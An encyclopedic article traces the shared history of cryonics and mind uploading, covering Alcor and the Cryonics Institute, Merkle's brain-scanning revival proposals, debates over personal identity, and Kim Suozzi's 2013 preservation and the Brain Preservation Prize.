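# Cryonics and mind uploading: shared history, organisations and disputes

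## How cryonics and mind uploading came to share people and organisations

Cryonics is the practice of storing a person's body or brain at the temperature of liquid nitrogen after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Mind uploading is a proposed technology that would copy the information in a brain to a computer so that the mind continues there. Cryonics has existed as a service since the 1960s. Two American non-profit organisations, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation and the Cryonics Institute, hold most of the several hundred people now in storage. Nobody has uploaded a person. Neither idea requires the other, but since the late 1980s many of the same people have written about both, often in the same magazines.

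### What the procedures involve

According to EBSCO, a cryonics case in the United States begins when the patient's heart stops beating. A team, ideally already waiting, keeps the blood moving artificially, cools the body, and then replaces the blood with a cryoprotectant, an antifreeze solution that limits ice damage. For most of the history of cryonics, the cryoprotectant was glycerol, which reduces ice without eliminating it. In *A History of Cryonics*, Ben Best writes that research by 21st Century Medicine in the late 1990s showed that the right mixture could keep brain tissue entirely free of ice. Without ice, the tissue cools into a glass-like solid, a process called vitrification. Alcor began using such a mixture in 2001, and the Cryonics Institute vitrified its first patient in 2005. Some patients choose neuropreservation, in which only the head or brain is stored.

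The last step is storage in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. In a passage printed in the October 1989 issue of Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, the cryobiologist Peter Mazur estimated that cells could last more than 1,000 years at that temperature. Ordinary chemical reactions cannot occur, and the only damage comes from background radiation. Mazur thought the real difficulty was cooling cells to −196 °C and rewarming them without killing them. Large pieces of tissue also crack as they cool. Hugh Hixon of Alcor estimated in 1998 that cracks account for less than 1 per cent of the repair a patient would need, but added that the brain's blood vessels leak at the cracks, which rules out any repair method that relies on pumping fluid through the vessels.

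The goal of uploading is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Building one would require at least the connectome, the map of connections between neurons, though some authors also count everything that microscope images reveal about each connection. A human brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Most proposals involve recording them with a destructive scan, which removes the tissue layer by layer as it records it. This scan requires a brain that is rigid and no longer changing, and cryonics organisations store such brains.

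### The shared premise

Both movements assume that a person's memories and character lie in the physical structure of the brain, and that this structure can survive a halt in brain activity. The best-known form of this assumption comes from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who treats information-theoretic death as a fundamental concept in his case for cryonics (Merkle 1994). By that standard, a person whose heart and brain activity have stopped is not dead unless the damage is so great that no technology could, even in principle, work out what the structures holding memory and personality used to be.

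There is reasonable evidence that a brain can stop working and start again. The *Timeline of brain preservation* lists a 1954 experiment in which golden hamsters survived long term after about 60 per cent of the water in their brains had turned to ice. In 1970 Hossmann and Sato restored electrical activity in cat brains that had gone an hour without blood flow at normal body temperature. However, neither experiment cooled brains to anywhere near liquid-nitrogen temperature, and electrical activity alone does not show that memories have survived.

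The claim that memory is structural was less settled when cryonicists first took it up. The August 1988 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics* was largely about the biology of memory. In it, the writer Thomas Donaldson reviewed the neuroscientist Gary Lynch's theory that calcium entering a synapse activates an enzyme that breaks down a membrane protein, which uncovers extra receptors and makes the synapse more responsive. Donaldson thought this probably explained one stage of memory formation, but pointed out that the known changes lasted for hours or days, while a lasting memory needs changes that persist for months. Doctors remain divided on whether preservation could keep enough of what underlies long-term memory and personality to permit revival. In a survey of more than 330 American physicians, published in May 2026 and reported in the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, the median estimate of the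 likelihood was 25.5 per cent.

Cryonics and uploading differ in what they would do with the preserved structure. Cryonics has traditionally aimed for in situ repair, which means mending the original tissue in place and then restarting it. Uploading would scan the structure and run a copy on a machine, and a destructive scan would leave no original to restart. But the two rely on much the same information. Hixon expected most of the repair work to go into nerve tracts and synapses that decay had damaged but whose original form "can still be inferred". Both repairing this damage and building a model from a scan would first require inferring that original form.

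### The founding organisations

Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, got his idea from Neil R. Jones's science-fiction story "The Jameson Satellite", which he read in 1931. In the story, a professor arranges for his corpse to be sent into orbit, where the cold preserves it. Millions of years later, mechanical beings find him and move his brain into a mechanical body. Ettinger became a college physics teacher, and in 1962 he privately published *The Prospect of Immortality*, which set out methods and reasons for freezing the dead. Doubleday published it in 1964, after Isaac Asimov assured the firm that the scientific assumptions were reasonable, though he thought the idea socially undesirable.

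On 12 January 1967, Robert Nelson's Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, a psychology professor. He is the earliest person frozen who is still preserved today, and Best counts him as the only one of the 17 people cryonicists preserved between 1967 and 1973 who is still in liquid nitrogen. In 1979 journalists entered Nelson's vault in a cemetery at Chatsworth, California, and found nine badly decomposed bodies.

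Fred and Linda Chamberlain worked in Nelson's society until 1971, when they lost confidence in him, partly because he refused to show them where he kept the patients. This distrust led them to found Alcor in 1972. Its first patient, in 1976, was Fred Chamberlain's father, who was also the first person to undergo neuropreservation. Ettinger founded the Cryonics Institute in Michigan in 1976 and ran it until 2003. His mother became its first patient in 1977.

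One of the earliest academic proposals for uploading relied on freezing the brain. George M. Martin, a pathologist who studied ageing, published "Brief Proposal on Immortality: An Interim Solution" in 1971, a year before Alcor was founded. He assumed that future techniques would read the information out of brains preserved by cold and transfer it to computers.

### The Extropians and Alcor's magazine

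Cryonicists of the 1980s mostly placed their hopes in nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, rather than in mind uploading. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described this technology and gave a chapter to cryonics and the possibility that such machines could repair freezing damage. Alcor's membership began to grow sharply at about this time, although publicity from a legal fight over one of its patients also contributed.

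Uploading entered the cryonics magazines as the subject of a quarrel. In July 1988 Ettinger attacked its supporters, then often called "downloaders", in *The Immortalist*, and a series of heated letters followed. Merkle tried to calm the dispute with an article in the March 1989 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics*. He conceded that a computer model of a brain would eventually diverge from the original, because small errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts. He doubted that this mattered if the errors were smaller than the random thermal disturbances a living brain already tolerates. He considered the question of whether the model would be conscious largely unanswerable without an agreed definition of consciousness.

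Merkle concluded that cryonics did not need an answer. He took uploading seriously, but his case for cryonics did not depend on it. He thought at least one method of revival would probably prove workable, called molecular repair an excellent candidate, and was content to leave the choice to whoever was looking after the patients when the time came. That October, Alcor's magazine devoted 24 pages to his paper on repairing the brain molecule by molecule.

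It is harder to say what ordinary members thought about uploading. In 1988 Max O'Connor, a young Alcor member in Los Angeles who later changed his name to Max More, sent out a questionnaire of some 70 questions. He published the results in September and October 1989, with comments by Mike Perry of Alcor. He did not ask about uploading, so the nearest evidence is indirect. *Engines of Creation* was the most widely read of the 11 books on his list, with 56 readers among the members signed up for preservation, compared with 51 for *The Prospect of Immortality*. Of the 68 such members who gave a definite answer about the damage done by current methods, 63 called it severe but potentially or almost certainly reversible. The median guess for the date of revival was in the decade beginning in 2100. These answers are consistent with members expecting repair, but they do not show how many would have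 accepted uploading.

About 70 signed-up members answered the question on their chances of revival, while Alcor's signed-up membership was growing from 108 to 136. That is a good response rate, though enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

The October 1989 issue also carried a small advertisement for a magazine called *Extropy*, which cost $8 for four issues and covered topics including "immortalism, nanotechnology, memetics, AI, space colonization". Members had returned their questionnaires to the same address. More went on to co-found the Extropy Institute, which became a centre of early transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through science and technology. *Extropy* published an article on uploading by Merkle in 1993 and Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" in 1994. Hanson, an economist, asked what would happen to wages and population if emulated people arrived before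 other forms of advanced AI and could be copied cheaply. He later started the blog Overcoming Bias, one of the places where the rationalist community took shape.

In 1998, Alcor's magazine published an introduction to uploading by Joseph Strout, a doctoral student in neuroscience. He wrote it for readers who assumed that nanotechnology would revive them. He suspected that many of them would never have signed up without that hope, and warned that repairing widely damaged cells might be extremely difficult or even impossible. He presented uploading as another way to revive them. He also thought it would help with recruitment, since someone who doubted one route might accept the other. It suited neuropreservation especially well, he thought, because nobody would need to grow a new body and join it to the old head. He wrote that "cryonics patients are partly uploaded already", because the first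 step in his proposed method was the same perfusion and freezing that Alcor already performed.

That sentence overstates the case, since freezing a brain records nothing about it. Strout makes a sounder practical argument, that a person who has paid for storage loses nothing by having a second possible route to revival, provided they would regard the result as survival. The same issue of the magazine printed a letter from a new Dutch transhumanist society that listed a cryonics first-aid network among its main goals, so ideas passed between the two movements in both directions.

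The links between cryonics and mind uploading continued into the 2020s. Alcor chose More as its president and chief executive in January 2011. In 2019 its magazine, *Cryonics*, profiled Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has spent much of his career promoting whole brain emulation. In 2020 the magazine's four-member editorial board included More, Merkle and Perry. Perry, a computer scientist, worked at Alcor for nearly four decades and became a neuropreservation patient there after his death in April 2026.

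All of this concerns Alcor far more than the Cryonics Institute. Ettinger's hostility to uploading is one likely reason. Neuropreservation may be another, because people who already think the body is replaceable can more easily accept that the brain might be too. About half of Alcor's patients have chosen neuropreservation, while the Cryonics Institute does not offer it.

### The two organisations today

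Alcor had 1,442 members and 248 patients on 28 February 2025, according to CryoComparisons, an independent comparison site. A 2026 version of the encyclopedia entry *Cryonics Institute* lists 2,322 members for that organisation, including 278 already in storage, which leaves 2,044 living members. The two membership figures are not directly comparable, because Alcor counts only people who have completed all legal and financial arrangements for their preservation, while the Cryonics Institute also counts people who have not funded theirs. In 2015 the institute stopped publishing the number of fully funded members, which had been about 550 in 2014.

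Prices differ even more. CryoComparisons' *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute* lists $220,000 for a whole body at Alcor and $80,000 for neuropreservation. The Cryonics Institute charges $28,000 for the whole body of a lifetime member, $35,000 for a member who pays annually and $45,000 for a non-member. Much of the gap exists because Alcor's price includes an emergency team that waits at the bedside and transports the patient. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* attributes $135,000 of the whole-body price to this service. A Cryonics Institute member who wants similar help must hire an outside company for $60,000 or more, which brings the institute's lowest whole-body price to at least $88,000, about two-fifths of Alcor's.

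Members also pay annual dues. Alcor multiplies a new member's age by $15, so someone who joins at 30 pays $450 a year (*Membership Dues*). The Cryonics Institute charges about $120 a year, or $1,250 for life.

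## Reviving a preserved brain by scanning it, and whether the person survives

In 1998 Strout offered Alcor's members uploading as a second possible route to revival. Merkle's *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018) described three routes: in situ repair, a molecular scan followed by physical rebuilding, and a molecular scan followed by whole brain emulation. A molecular scan records the type and position of every atom in the tissue. Each route requires machines of atomic precision that nobody can yet build. Cryonicists have never agreed on whether the patient would survive the process, which is partly a philosophical question, unlike the technical question of whether a scan could recover the information in a preserved brain.

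### Three routes to revival

For in situ repair, robots about 2 microns across, which Merkle calls cryobots, would tunnel through the blood vessels at liquid-nitrogen temperature until they were within about 20 microns of every point in the brain. They would then assess the tissue region by region. Where the cryoprotectant had worked well, they would warm the tissue until it was liquid and then continue the repair. Where it had not penetrated, or where the tissue had cracked, they would take a molecular scan of the damaged region, send the data to computers outside the body and rebuild the region while it was still cold. If the blood vessels were too damaged for the robots to recognise and follow, Merkle would scan the whole patient instead.

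Scanning and rebuilding would treat the whole brain the way in situ repair treats its worst regions. Software would turn the scan of the damaged brain into a description of a healthy one. A manufacturing system, which Merkle likens to a 3D printer for atoms, would build that brain at low temperature and then warm it rapidly. The patient would wake with a biological brain, but it could be made of newly assembled matter if the scan destroyed the original.

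Emulation would skip the manufacturing, and the patient would wake on a computer, perhaps in a virtual world. Merkle thinks some members might prefer this, because an emulated person could make regular backups and expand their mind.

### How the scan would work

Merkle's most detailed proposal uses scanning probe microscopes, which sense a surface with a tip about the size of a molecule. The machine records the exposed face of the brain and copies the data to several separate stores. After confirming the copies, it removes the recorded layer and repeats the process on the next one. It confirms the copies first because removing a layer destroys it, and Merkle accepts that the patient would be dead if the data were then lost.

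Merkle spaces the tips 100 nanometres apart, so each tip covers a square 100 nanometres on a side. At a resolution of 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, that square contains 1 million points (1,000 × 1,000). A tip that takes 10 million readings a second covers it in 0.1 seconds. If the machine goes 1 nanometre deeper every 0.1 seconds, it advances 0.864 millimetres a day. Merkle rounds this to 1 millimetre, so a brain 100 millimetres thick would take about 100 days, or 116 without the rounding.

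The scan is this fast only because it uses so many tips. To cover a face 100 millimetres square, the machine needs a trillion tips, in a million rows of a million, which together would produce 10 billion billion readings a second. Nobody has built anything like it. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to check the stored data and remove each layer, although the method depends on both. It assumes layers 1 nanometre thick, which is several atoms deep. If the machine had to record a new surface every 0.1 nanometres, the same tips would need a little over three years. That delay hardly matters to a patient in liquid nitrogen, so the arithmetic supports Merkle's broader point that scanning time need not be the obstacle. He also suggests that scanners working from inside the capillaries, which have about 1,000 times the surface area, could finish in a few hours.

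The amount of data would be enormous. Merkle allows 126 bits for a single atom: 40 for each of three coordinates and 6 for its type. A molecule with one standard shape needs only about 200 bits, because its type, position and orientation fix the positions of all its atoms. He estimates that a brain has about a billion billion billion points, and hopes that the electricity for a billion calculations on each point will one day cost $10,000. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $28 million.

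A scan of a cryonics patient would show a damaged brain, so software would have to infer its healthy structure. Merkle (1994), in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compared this to breaking a code. Freezing scrambles the brain's structure as a cipher machine scrambles a message, and the analyst looks for the original that best explains the result. This works only if the original contains redundancy. English has more e's than b's, for example, so a proposed decoding with equal numbers of both is probably wrong. Nerve tissue also has redundancy, since the sheath around a cut nerve fibre can survive and show where the fibre ran. By 2018 Merkle expected deep learning to do much of this work. He accepted that reconstruction becomes harder as damage increases, until the data no longer point to a single original.

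### The argument that no method can beat a full scan

Merkle claims that no method of revival can do better than one that begins with a molecular scan. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A method that starts from the preserved tissue can use only the information in that tissue.
2. A molecular scan captures all of that information.
3. Warm tissue continues to deteriorate during repair, as ruptured membranes leak and damaged molecules break down further. A scan does not change, so software can take as long as it needs.
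4. Therefore no method can recover more than a scan can, and if a scan is not enough, too little of the person's memory and personality remains in the brain.

The first premise is hard to dispute, although it omits letters, videos and friends' memories, which could supplement any method. The second is nearly true by definition, but it applies only to a perfect scan, and a real one would make errors. The third is a strong objection to warming a badly damaged brain and hoping that biological repair can keep up. It is a much weaker objection to in situ repair as Merkle describes it, because the cryobots would mend the worst regions before warming them.

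The conclusion is about information, so to show that the person survives, Merkle also needs the premise that whoever wakes with the recovered information is the patient. If a non-destructive scan let engineers build a perfect second brain while the original stayed in storage, the scan would have recovered everything, but many people would say the patient was still in storage. Merkle knows his readers disagree about this. He expects some patients to accept a destructive scan only as a last resort, and a few to refuse one even if that means they never wake. He therefore wants more research on non-destructive scanning, which would suit everyone, but nobody had published a detailed proposal for doing it on the scale of a human brain.

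Merkle's proposed test of a revival method also leaves open whether the person survives. Tiny devices would record every nerve impulse in the brain of a terminally ill volunteer, and software would build an emulation from the recordings. After the volunteer's legal death, a team would preserve the brain by methods like those Alcor has used on its patients, scan it and build another emulation from the scan. Merkle calls the percentage match between the two emulations the "revival fidelity". Nobody would switch on the emulation from the scan, because he thinks an experimental revival might create a new person who had never consented to it. A score of 100 per cent would show that preservation and scanning had lost nothing, but an exact copy of the volunteer would score the same as the surviving volunteer.

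### Which route might come first

Merkle thinks emulation might become available before rebuilding, and rebuilding before in situ repair. A destructive scanner is conceptually simple, whereas in situ repair needs robots that can navigate frozen blood vessels. Emulation also avoids having to manufacture a body. This order depends on neuroscientists knowing how to turn a scan into a working model, and whether they will is disputed.

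If he is right, patients may have to choose between leaving storage early and keeping their original brain. They cannot express a preference once in storage, so Merkle wants Alcor to give members a form to record one. Others had worried about this before him. Fred and Linda Chamberlain, Alcor's founders, presented papers on planning for revival at a Cryonics Institute conference in 1989. They later wrote in a journal from Terasem, a transhumanist organisation, that they wanted to be revived only if they could be revived together.

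### Ettinger's objections

According to Fight Aging!'s *A Copy of the Self*, cryonicists are quite divided between people who would accept a running emulation as survival and people who want their original brain repaired. By the end of his life, Ettinger firmly favoured repair, but his early writing suggests the opposite view. Hughes's *The Future of Death* quotes the 1965 edition of *The Prospect of Immortality*, in which Ettinger called identity "man-made and relative, rather than natural and absolute". He thought a later person could be identical to an earlier one to a greater or lesser degree, depending on the standard chosen.

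Ettinger set out his later view in the book *Youniverse*, which he finished at 90. Croft (2025), in *Youniverse*, a blog post about the book, dates its publication to 2009. Prisco (2004), in *Youniverse, by Robert Ettinger (Sneak Preview)*, had reviewed an early draft. In it Ettinger considered a series of cases and asked whether the person would still be the same at the end of each. He answered "definitely yes" for someone who wakes up after surgery and "probably no" for someone whose brain scan runs on a computer centuries later. He mainly argued that we know brains can be conscious, but can only assume that computers can. He used the term "self-circuit" for the undiscovered combination of information and biological tissue that he believed produces consciousness.

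Ettinger also attacked his opponents' principle that two things are identical if nothing can distinguish them. Biostasis' *Down with uploading* quotes a message he sent to CryoNet, an online forum for cryonicists, in which he objected that the principle expresses only a preference about language. He also thought it useless, because whenever someone asks whether two things are distinguishable, the answer is yes.

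Ettinger's early and late views are hard to reconcile. If identity is relative to a chosen standard, anyone may choose a standard by which an upload counts as the same person, but the self-circuit makes survival depend on a physical fact that scientists might one day discover. The CryoNet message retains a trace of the earlier view, since Ettinger treats a claim about identity there as a choice of words.

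His point about consciousness is a good reason for doubt, though it does not show that uploading would fail. Prisco replied that people constantly act on unproven assumptions, such as that they will wake up tomorrow. This comparison is weak, because people have woken up every morning of their lives, while nobody has established that any computer is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a better reply in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that behave identically, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to vanish when a single part was replaced, or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He assumes for the sake of the argument that electronic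 parts can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do.

Ettinger's doubt that computers can be conscious does not apply to scanning a preserved brain and rebuilding it, because the result is a living brain. An objection to this method has to be about identity, since the rebuilt brain could be conscious but belong to a different person from the one who was preserved. Cryonicists call this the copy problem.

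### The pattern view

Many supporters of scanning hold the pattern view of identity, that a person survives wherever the right pattern of mental organisation continues, whatever it is made of. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth defends this view partly with evidence from medicine. To operate on some brain aneurysms, surgeons cool the patient's brain to about 10 °C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating, yet patients have gone on to live normal lives, so a person can survive an interruption in brain activity.

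Hayworth then distinguishes the "point of view" self, which is a person's experience at a given moment, from the "memory" self, which is the store of memories, skills and habits in the brain's wiring. He thinks people wrongly identify with the point-of-view self. He argues that it contains very little, and that most of that is common to everyone, since his own happiness feels more like a friend's happiness than like his own sadness. People can also lose a great deal without noticing it in their experience at a given moment. A lone hiker whose stroke destroyed the ability to understand speech might notice nothing until somebody spoke. Clive Wearing, who lost his memories of his past and his ability to form new ones, repeatedly wrote in his notebook that he had only just become conscious, but seemed normal while playing the piano. Hayworth concludes that the memory self makes each person unique,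 so copying it and running the copy would preserve the person.

The surgical evidence is strong, but the same brain restarts after those operations, so the evidence supports in situ repair at least as well as uploading. Wearing's case is awkward for Hayworth, because most people would say Wearing survived losing his memories. Uniqueness does not settle whether the person survives either. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same memory self, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. Hayworth partly concedes this when he writes that science supplies facts without value judgements, and that each person must decide which self to identify with.

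Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, denies that a copy differs from an original. In *Timeless Identity* he argues that quantum physics gives atoms no individual identity, so having the original atoms cannot make someone the original. He writes of a body and its duplicate, "There is no copy; there are two originals." This is a good argument against the view that survival requires exactly the same matter, but Chalmers suspects that nobody holds it. Someone can accept that atoms are interchangeable and still think that survival requires an unbroken physical process between the old brain and the new one.

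Robin Hanson treats survival as a matter of definition. In Econlib's *I don’t want to achieve immortality through my work*, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls asking Hanson whether he would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then shot his biological body. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller," and added that it all depended on what he chose to define as himself. Caplan called this circular, and asked why Hanson did not define himself as his Y chromosome and save himself the trouble of cryonics. Hanson's answer is close to Ettinger's view in 1965, and Caplan's objection works against both.

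Mike Perry's *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival* starts from the position that science cannot resolve the copy problem. An upload with all of a patient's memories would sincerely report that it had survived whether or not the pattern view was true, so its report could not settle the question.

### Chalmers on preserved brains

Chalmers thinks that if doctors restarted a preserved brain, it would be natural to say that the patient had woken from a long coma. If someone instead built an upload without ever restarting the brain, the patient's survival would depend on whether people survive uploading in general, and he presents an argument on each side.

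David Chalmers's argument against survival begins with a scan that leaves Dave's brain unharmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, the biological original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave). BioDave seems to be Dave, and DigiDave seems to be someone new. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could change that. Chalmers's argument for survival begins with surgeons who replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he should still be there after 100 months. It is hard to see why replacing the brain over hours or seconds instead would make a difference, and instant destructive uploading is the limit of speeding up this process.

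The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must fail. An optimist can answer the BioDave argument with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, Dave can survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, even though they are different people. Keith Wiley defends a similar position, called branching identity, in an article for Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes whole brain emulation. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement are essential. A ship can remain the same ship while a crew replaces its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but says he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading.

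The pessimist's reply is especially relevant to cryonics because in Chalmers's strongest case for gradual uploading, the person stays conscious throughout, and a patient in liquid nitrogen is not conscious. Doctors would have to restart the original brain, and so revive the patient, before they could upload it in this way.

Professional philosophers are also divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Merkle's procedure is much the same, except that time passes between the destructive scan and the rebuilding.

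### The two rooms

In 2015 the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that a simulation would be a new person, whose conscious experience the original could not share. Hayworth replied with a thought experiment in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. A person and an exact copy wake up in separate but identical rooms, and someone blows up one of the rooms at random. Hayworth argued that, for anyone who believes people are purely physical, the situation is symmetrical, so it cannot matter whether the explosion kills the original or the copy. He accused Hendricks of vitalism, the belief that living things contain some non-physical essence.

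Replying in the comments, Hendricks agreed that neither person would be more real or more conscious than the other. But he said each would rather the explosion happened in the other room, and neither would regard the other as equivalent to himself. He thought evolved instincts of self-preservation could explain this without vitalism. He also doubted that thought experiments with so many unrealistic assumptions were a good guide to what future technology will do.

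Hendricks is right that the people in the rooms are separate once both are awake, and that each has a life to lose. This makes it hard to accept Hanson's claim that he would only have become smaller. But a destructive scan never creates this situation, because the original is gone before the copy wakes. The person deciding exists before the scan and wants to know whether the copy's future will be their own. Hendricks's answer does not settle this, because people would have an evolved wish to stay out of the explosion whichever theory of identity was true.

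### Choosing a route without knowing the answer

In a 2018 editorial, Aschwin de Wolf, the editor of Alcor's magazine, supported a wager that Alexandre Erler had proposed there the year before. The editorial appeared in the same issue as the first part of Merkle's article (Alcor, 2018). The wager is that in situ repair is the prudent choice because, if it succeeds, the patient survives on any of the competing theories. If a destructive scan and emulation succeed, the patient survives only if a computer can be conscious and the emulation counts as the same person.

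This is good advice for a patient whom either method could restore. It is weaker for a badly damaged patient, because Merkle thinks some of Alcor's patients would have a better chance with a complete scan. The wager also leaves out the risk of spending extra years in storage waiting for in situ repair. There is also no sharp line between the two options, because cryobots would rebuild damaged regions from local scans, and in a bad case those regions might make up most of the brain. Patients who insist on keeping their original tissue would have to decide how much is enough.

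De Wolf accepts that in situ repair may require a non-destructive scan and a computer model of the repaired brain, but he considers it imprudent to instruct Alcor to discard the original brain and run the model instead. Alcor already lets members state how they want to be revived, though De Wolf questions whether anyone can yet give informed consent to anything except biological repair. He warns that if consciousness requires a biological brain, or if destroying the original ends the person, the wrong choice could mean "certain death, despite having received an excellent cryopreservation".

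## Kim Suozzi's preservation and the choice between cold and chemicals

De Wolf's warning concerns a patient whose brain is in excellent condition, but outsiders can rarely judge how well a cryonics organisation has preserved someone. Kim Suozzi's case is unusually well documented. She died of brain cancer in January 2013, aged 23, and Alcor preserved her head. Amy Harmon (2015) described Suozzi's last two years in *A Dying Young Woman’s Hope in Cryonics and a Future*, a front-page *New York Times* article published that September. Alcor also published a detailed case report, which it later corrected.

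### How Suozzi came to Alcor

Suozzi studied cognitive science at Truman State University in Missouri. One of her courses assigned *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an AI researcher who expected people to upload their minds within a few decades. She wrote in a term paper that his timeline might be drastically wrong, but she accepted the premise. She used to tell her boyfriend, Josh Schisler, "You are a pattern of electrical signals." In March 2011 she had a seizure, and doctors found a glioblastoma, an incurable brain tumour. Surgeons removed it, but a year later it returned in her brain stem, where they could not operate.

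Most people pay for cryonics with life insurance, which was not an option for Suozzi because she had terminal cancer. Her father refused to pay Alcor's $80,000 fee for neuropreservation, so in August 2012 she appealed for donations on Reddit. Some users were hostile, but others gave money. A Google engineer donated $1,000 and offered to cover the full amount if she could not raise it. The Society for Venturism, a group of long-standing cryonics supporters, contributed, and her mother signed over a $10,000 insurance policy. According to *Cryonic Brain Preservation* (2013), a post on a Boston University blog, Alcor's board accepted her as a charity case and reduced its costs, but still put the full $25,000 into the fund for her long-term care.

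Suozzi and Schisler imagined her returning in an artificial body or a computer simulation, though she did not rule out having her brain repaired. She thought digital repair might be easier than physical recovery, and told him she would rather survive in a damaged form than not at all.

### The delay and the procedure

In early January 2013 Suozzi entered a hospice near Alcor's headquarters in Scottsdale, Arizona. She stopped eating and drinking so that she would die before the tumour consumed more of her brain. The hospice discharged her on 15 January because her condition seemed stable, and her family moved her to a rented apartment nearby.

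Chana de Wolf's case report for Alcor, *Cryopreservation of Kim Suozzi* (*Cryonics* magazine, 2014), gives a timetable of what followed. At about 5:55 a.m. on 17 January, Suozzi took what Schisler later assumed was her last breath. The first member of Alcor's team arrived 15 minutes later, but no one on the team could touch her until a medical professional had pronounced her dead. Her family packed ice around her head and chest. The hospice had promised a nurse within 20 minutes, but the call came at a change of shift and the nurse did not arrive until 6:59.

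The team started mechanical chest compressions at 7:03, 68 minutes after that last breath. They gave her drugs to dissolve blood clots and protect the brain, and cooled her in an ice bath. Dead batteries stopped the compression device for five minutes and delayed the temperature recordings. At Alcor, the surgical team removed her head at 9:43, washed out the blood and began adding cryoprotectant at 10:19. By 12:45 the fluid leaving her head was concentrated enough to vitrify. They kept pumping in cryoprotectant for another half an hour, then cooled the head to −196 °C over about four days.

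### Two readings of the same scan

Cryoprotectant normally draws water out of the brain, making it shrink away from the skull. Alcor had long treated this shrinkage as its main sign of success. Suozzi's left hemisphere had pulled back only a few millimetres, and her right hemisphere had not moved. A CT scan seemed to show a little cryoprotectant in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and poor penetration beneath it. Chana de Wolf concluded that the success of perfusion appeared "negligible", and suspected that the hour's delay and pressure from the tumour were to blame. Harmon gave a slightly more hopeful account, writing that the cryoprotectant appeared to have reached only the outer part of the brain, leaving the rest vulnerable to ice.

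In October 2015, a month after Harmon's article, Alcor calibrated the scan to show the concentration of cryoprotectant and got a much better result. According to Alcor's *Corrigendum (correction) for Case A-2643*, about half the brain's volume, excluding the tumour and the fluid-filled ventricles, had a concentration near or above the level needed for vitrification. The rest had frozen with varying degrees of protection. Water releases heat as it freezes, which would have interrupted the steady fall in temperature. Neither of the two probes recorded such an interruption, which is evidence against freezing, but only in the tissue touching the probes.

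Alcor now presumes that the hour without circulation opened the blood-brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels that restricts what can pass into the tissue. Cryoprotectant could then enter the brain instead of only drawing water out, which would explain why the brain did not shrink. Chana de Wolf blamed the same delay for the poor result. Another Alcor patient with a brain tumour, but no long delay, had shown the usual shrinkage.

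This is Alcor's interpretation of its own case, although it had also published the unfavourable first reading. The correction gives good reason to think that ice did not form in much of Suozzi's brain. It is not evidence that her memories survived, because a CT scan can show cryoprotectant and ice but cannot show synapses, which are about 100 nanometres wide, thousands of times smaller than anything a medical scanner can resolve. The scan also cannot show how an hour without blood flow affected the connections between her neurons.

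### The Brain Preservation Prize

Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2009 to find out whether anyone could preserve those connections. The following year, after an anonymous donor gave $100,000, the foundation announced a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain. Judges had to be able to follow the connections between neurons under an electron microscope, and the brain had to be likely to last at least 100 years. The foundation offered one award for a small brain, such as a rabbit's, and another for a large one, such as a pig's.

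Suozzi spoke at Alcor's conference in October 2012, where an argument broke out over this question. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist and adviser to the foundation, pointed out that Alcor had never published a three-dimensional image of brain tissue preserved by its method, even from an animal. Alcor's two-dimensional images could show that a synapse was present, but not which neurons it connected.

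Greg Fahy, chief scientist of 21st Century Medicine, which developed Alcor's cryoprotectant, defended Alcor's approach. In 2009 his team had soaked slices of rabbit brain in the cryoprotectant, cooled them to cryogenic temperatures and rewarmed them, and the neurons still responded to electrical stimulation. He could not enter whole brains for the prize because shrinkage packed the neurons so tightly that their connections were nearly impossible to see. Hayworth did not think a response in a slice showed that the connections throughout a brain had survived, and said they had to be visible for him to believe it.

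Three months later, Aschwin de Wolf objected in *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation* (2013) that this test favoured chemical fixation, which locks brain structure in place with chemicals such as glutaraldehyde. Microscopists already fix tissue before they examine it, so judges would be comparing fixed brains with images of other fixed brains. If the prize had rewarded living function, fixed brains could not have won. He wanted a prize that tested both structure and function.

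De Wolf was right that a picture cannot show whether tissue still works, but Hayworth's doubt about slices was also reasonable. Cryoprotectant soaks into a slice through its cut surfaces, whereas in a whole brain it has to cross the blood-brain barrier, which causes the shrinkage.

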